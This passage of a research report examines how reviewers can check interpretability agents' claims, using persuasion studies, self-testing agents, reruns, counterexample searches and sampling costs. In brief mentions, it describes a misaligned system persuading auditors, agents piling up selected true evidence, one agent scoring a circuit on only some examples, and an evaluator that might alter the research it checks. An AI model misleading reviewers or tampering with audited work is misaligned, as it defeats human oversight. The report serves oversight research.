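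*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against stronger opponents, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They shifted people's agreement with a UK policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The models shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This experiment measured opinions, which have no correct answer, so it can't show how often people accepted falsehoods.

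The study suggests why the models were more persuasive. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of a debater's messages, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

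Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's advantage to confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In the later experiments, the models used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for this didn't reduce the models' advantage, so the role of confident wording remains unsettled. If the number of claims persuades people, this is a concern for interpretability reports, because an agent can easily produce dozens of real measurements that all test the same idea.

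The models' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the team contacted them again five to ten months later. Such fading would help little in interpretability, because a reviewer decides soon after reading the report, and other people may keep using the description long after the reviewer has forgotten the argument.

### Why this is only indirect evidence about reviewers

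The participants in these experiments were members of the public talking to a persuader instructed to change their minds. An interpretability agent is instructed to describe a unit, and its reviewer usually reads a finished report. Liu's quiz takers also couldn't search the web, whereas a reviewer with access to the neural network can open the log or run another image through the unit. This should make an expert reviewer harder to mislead than a quiz taker, if the reviewer has time to check.

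Other differences could leave reviewers worse off than the quiz takers. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of the questions right, so they had some knowledge to check a false argument against, while a reviewer often has no independent idea of what a unit does. In the policy experiments, the models' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more). Reviewers also rarely learn which of their past approvals were mistakes, so they may not develop the resistance that quiz takers did.

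Hackenburg and colleagues name auditors of AI systems among the people a misaligned system might try to persuade. But their participants were online volunteers, and no one in their experiments or Liu's could pause an argument to run a test.

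## Checks that let a reviewer test an agent's claim

A reviewer who can't judge a report by how convincing it is needs a test whose result the agent doesn't control. Some agents have built-in checks that require no time or money from the reviewer, but the agent or a copy of its underlying model runs them. Outside checks take time or money but provide evidence that the agent didn't select.

### A describer that hasn't seen the hypothesis

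Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA a separate describer, a fresh copy of GPT-4V that doesn't see the agent's hypotheses, to limit confirmation bias. An agent expecting bow ties is more likely than this describer to mistake a dark smudge under a chin for one. The describer can report on the highlighted region of each image or on what a group of images has in common.

The describer should be most useful when an image generator doesn't follow its prompt. If the picture titled "man in a bow tie" shows no bow tie, the describer will probably report an open collar, which gives MAIA a reason to discard the low activation.

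But MAIA decides when to use the describer. The team saw it do so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images had a complicated mix of content, so it may never use the describer in a run where its first hypothesis seems to work. MAIA also picks the images, and the describer can only report what they show.

The describer may not be completely blind either. In SAIA's documentation, the function takes a title for each image, and the worked example uses the generation prompts as titles. If those titles reach the describer, its input includes what the agent asked for.

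Nobody has measured how much the describer helps, because the team left it in place when it tested MAIA with different tools.

### SAIA tests its own conclusion

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, SAIA must test each conclusion before it can finish, however confident it is. A separate copy of SAIA's backbone model receives the conclusion and writes 20 image prompts, all of which include the object that the model under study should recognise. Ten also include the feature that SAIA thinks the model under study relies on, and ten leave it out. An image generator makes the pictures, and the model under study scores them. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, the run ends. If not, SAIA gets the pictures and scores back and starts another round of experiments.

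In one run, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. But the highest-scoring test pictures showed a child playing with the bear, so SAIA switched to that explanation. The prompt for this stage attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", perhaps to make the model more willing to abandon it.

Most runs stop after two to four rounds. A run that reaches the limit of ten returns the conclusion that did best, even though none passed. A reviewer should therefore check whether the final conclusion passed the test. A full ten-round run costs about $3.

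To measure the benefit, the team built 130 detectors with known biases of 18 types. Each detector combines a program that looks for an object, such as a bird, with one that looks for a condition, such as a beach background. The detector's score drops if the object is there but the condition isn't. The team compared SAIA with three alternatives:

- a one-shot method that, like MILAN, works only from the highest-scoring images
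- a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's backbone and tools but no self-test
- the best of ten runs of that MAIA-style agent

One measure was the share of 20 new images for which a description correctly predicted a high or low score. SAIA's share rose over the rounds towards that of the true description, and ended above all three alternatives. Some of that rise results from the method's design, because SAIA repeats almost the same test until it passes. Its higher share than the best of ten runs is more informative, because that run was also chosen by this measure. That comparison suggests that an agent gains more from seeing how its conclusion failed than from starting again.

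The other measure used a GPT-4 judge, which saw the true description and chose which of two candidates was closer to it. When the bias was strong, the judge preferred SAIA to the three alternatives 59% to 62% of the time, and 50% would mean no difference. A 60% preference could arise if SAIA were clearly better on one detector in five and tied on the rest. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence than the first measure because SAIA never sees the true description.

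### What the self-test misses

The team also built ten detectors that depend on two features. Five need both features, as in a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and the other five need only one. The table shows how many of the five detectors fell into each group.

| Detector needs | Agent | Found neither feature | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
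| Both features | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Either feature | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either feature | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are tiny, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. Suppose SAIA concludes that the detector responds to wooden benches, when it actually needs a wooden bench on a beach. Most of the wooden benches in the test pictures will be in parks or on streets, so they will score low and the conclusion will fail. Now suppose the detector responds to a bench that is either wooden or on a beach. The wooden benches will all score high, the metal benches in parks will score low, and the conclusion will pass. Only a metal bench on a beach would reveal the mistake, and a test writer working from the conclusion would have no reason to ask for one.

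The self-test is therefore good at catching a description that is too broad but poor at catching one that omits a second trigger, like the silk scarf in the bow-tie example. It should do better with a description that adds an unnecessary detail, as in MAIA's underwater case, where the low-scoring set would have included the same subject on dry land.

The copy that writes the tests also has the same assumptions as the agent. SAIA did worse on detectors that reverse a common association, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, and the team suggests that the backbone model's assumptions may be why.

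The test also depends on the image generator. When the team replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with blank ones, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of cases and ignored the bad images or changed its approach. Another experiment used a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man, and the team varied how often the generator drew men when SAIA's prompt specified "a person". SAIA always found the bias but took longer when the generator drew mostly men, because there were fewer images of women to compare.

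### Why a second reader needs new evidence

Having another person or model read the agent's report can catch careless mistakes, but it does little to correct for how the agent selected its evidence, because the second reader sees the same pictures and can reasonably make the same inference.

The acceptance rates from Irons and colleagues (98% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, for people who read a one-sided explanation) show how much is at stake. With half of an agent's claims wrong, approval by one such reviewer left only 62% of the accepted claims correct. Suppose a claim needs approval from two reviewers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share is

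$$\frac{0.98^2}{0.98^2 + 0.60^2} \approx 73\%$$

If the same explanation misleads both reviewers about the same claims, the figure stays near 62% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that AI reviewers given the same selected true material still accepted more than half of the unsupported claims.

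New evidence can change a reviewer's judgment. In the earlier bow-tie illustration, a second reader with no more skill than the first would reject the description the first reader approved, after drawing 15 pictures at random from the agent's 60.

### Inputs the agent never saw

The most direct way for a reviewer to get new evidence is to test the agent's description on inputs that someone other than the agent chose. The reviewer uses the description to predict which of these inputs will activate the unit, then scores the predictions. The San Diego study did this and found that most of MAIA's descriptions were of little use for predicting activations.

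The SAIA team ran a smaller version on two widely used models. SAIA had concluded, for example, that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector for self-driving, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The team then collected real photographs with and without each feature. These are the average scores, with the feature first and without it second:

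| Object | Model | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The team reads this as strong support for all five conclusions. The differences are all in the expected direction, and the pedestrian result is striking. But the gap for wine glasses shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, and without margins of error it could easily be chance.

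Real photographs also bring back a problem that generated pairs were meant to solve, because photographs with a crosswalk probably differ from those without one in several other ways, such as the distance to the pedestrian or how much of the body is visible. A description that holds up on both edited pairs and real photographs is much safer than one that passes only one test.

A reviewer can choose the photographs without a second model by sampling on activation alone, so that strongly activating images appear more often. Oikarinen and colleagues found this less accurate than their full method but much more accurate than sampling at random. It suits a reviewer who worries that the description leaves something out, because it is likely to turn up images that activate the unit but don't fit the description. It is less useful for finding images that fit the description but don't activate the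 unit.

The method also tests only what makes a unit respond, so it can't test claims about the unit's effect on the model's output, the subject of most circuit descriptions. The weight-swapping measure from Haklay and colleagues addresses a component's effect on the output, but it scores groups of components, not the wording of a description.

### A full log, and the means to rerun it

A complete log would show a reviewer the tests the agent ran but left out of its report. Such a log is easy to produce because every image passes through the interpreter to reach the unit, so the interpreter can record each prompt, picture and activation without the agent's help. SAIA's toolkit already logs these for each experiment and can export the run as a web page. Zaigrajew and colleagues keep more for LINE, including the images and the language model's reason for proposing each concept. With such a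 record, a reviewer can count how many images support each part of a description and look for strong activations that don't fit it.

There is little evidence on how much this helps. The nearest measurement comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates whole research projects, not descriptions of single units. It covers 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by agents and ten written by people. An AI evaluator, MechEvalAgent, received the plan, code, data and report for each and filled in a checklist of yes-or-no questions. One copy of the evaluator reran the experiments without seeing the report, so that it couldn't repeat the published numbers, and another copy compared the results.

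Three of the paper's authors filled in the same checklists by hand, which took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found, and 51 they had missed. The team then tested one version that could read only the report and another that could read all the files but not run the code. Their agreement with the human reviewers fell to about 45% on average, no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

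The restricted evaluators, including the one with only the report, tended to mark too many items as failures. They couldn't tell sound work from unsound work, so they rejected a lot of both. The version that could read everything but couldn't run anything is the more useful warning for interpretability reviewers, because its results suggest that a full log may not be enough unless someone also reruns part of it.

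In one project, an agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its runs, and found that the first agent had calculated the score on only some of the examples. The selection made the result look worse in this case, but checking whether 0.66 was plausible would not have revealed it.

Each project in the study had only one human judge, so we can't know how often two people would have agreed. MechEvalAgent failed an item if any of its three runs failed it, which probably increased the number of extra failures. The team also had to restrict MechEvalAgent's access to files after noticing that it might change the research it was checking. A reviewer who uses such a tool should give it a copy of the log and keep the original.

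### A second agent that looks for counterexamples

A second agent can try to disprove the description instead of repeating the first agent's tests. Given the description and access to the unit, it returns inputs that contradict the description, along with their activations. It should look for inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the description, and for inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

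In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on features that seem to respond to reasoning in a text. They started with 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. All were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is the usual evidence for calling something a reasoning feature.

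In the first test, which needed no agent, the team inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated a feature, such as "wait" or "but", into text with no reasoning in it. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, depending on the combination. Those features were probably responding to the words rather than the reasoning.

A language model then tested the remaining candidate features. For each one, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but that it expected to activate the feature, and it paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated the feature most. The features activated on the texts without reasoning but not on the paraphrases. No feature met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

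Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty for every number that isn't zero. A recurring word such as "wait" takes up one direction in the model's activations, so it costs little to keep, but the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and spreads thinly over many directions. In their simplified model, the varied part has strength *b* and spreads over *n* directions, and λ is the size of the penalty. The average amount of the varied part that survives is at most

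$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

If λ is half of *b* and *n* is 64, then *u* is 2, and at most about 5% survives. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and the team offers this only as motivation for its experiments. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a sparse autoencoder's features will be easy to describe from their top examples.

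These results concern labels made by comparing two sets of text, so they don't show how often the same attack would work against an agent's descriptions. The definition was also deliberately strict. Almost any description of a real unit has some exception, and a second agent with enough attempts will find it. The result is more useful as a rate, such as 3 contradictions in 40 attempts, with the number of attempts and the pass mark fixed beforehand.

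Someone also has to check that the counterexamples are valid, since a paraphrase that drops the reasoning is not evidence against the claim. A second agent that finds no counterexample may not have tried the right input, such as a scarf, especially if it has the same backbone as the first. Starting it with photographs that activate the unit moderately, which MAIA's exemplars leave out, would give it starting points that the first agent lacked.

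### Checking a random sample of descriptions

All of these checks take effort for each description. When there are too many descriptions to check them all, a reviewer can check a random sample and estimate how many in the whole batch are wrong.

With the 2025 version of the San Diego method, which used 90 images and two raters at 0.4 cents per rating, checking one description costs

$$90 \times 2 \times \$0.004 = \$0.72$$

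A sample of 100 descriptions costs $72. Suppose 30 of them turn out to be wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.09$$

The error rate for the batch is therefore about 30%, give or take 9 points. The team's later, more careful design costs $2.16 per description. The margins below assume that 30% of the sample is wrong.

| Descriptions in the sample | Cost at $0.72 each | Cost at $2.16 each | Margin of error |
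|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $18 | $54 | 18 points |
| 100 | $72 | $216 | 9 points |
| 400 | $288 | $864 | 4.5 points |

The reviewer has to draw the sample at random from all the descriptions in the batch, including any that look unfinished. If the agent or its developer picks the sample, the reviewer is again relying on selected evidence.

The method gives each description a correlation score, so the reviewer also has to set a pass mark beforehand, below which a description counts as wrong. Scores close to the mark will often fall on the wrong side because each score is an estimate. Suppose the check misjudges 10% of correct descriptions and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the batch is wrong, the sample will show about 34% wrong. A larger sample won't correct this error, and the 9-point margin doesn't include it.

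Checking a sample estimates the error rate of a batch, but it doesn't show whether a particular unchecked description is right. If a reviewer checks 100 of 1,000 descriptions and finds 30 wrong, about 270 of the other 900 are probably wrong too, and the reviewer can't tell which ones from how good their pictures look. The result helps a reviewer decide whether to use the batch at all, whether to change the agent's backbone or prompt, and how much to trust a conclusion that depends on many descriptions.

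When a decision depends on one unit, the reviewer has to check that unit's description. This may be affordable. A check at $0.72 costs about as much as the San Diego team spent to produce one of MAIA's descriptions. Checking all 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 layer would cost about $1,475 at that price, or $4,424 with the later design. For a project with a few dozen concepts, like the classifiers in *AnyBottle*, checking every description would cost less than $100 at the lower price, so the reviewer wouldn't need to sample.
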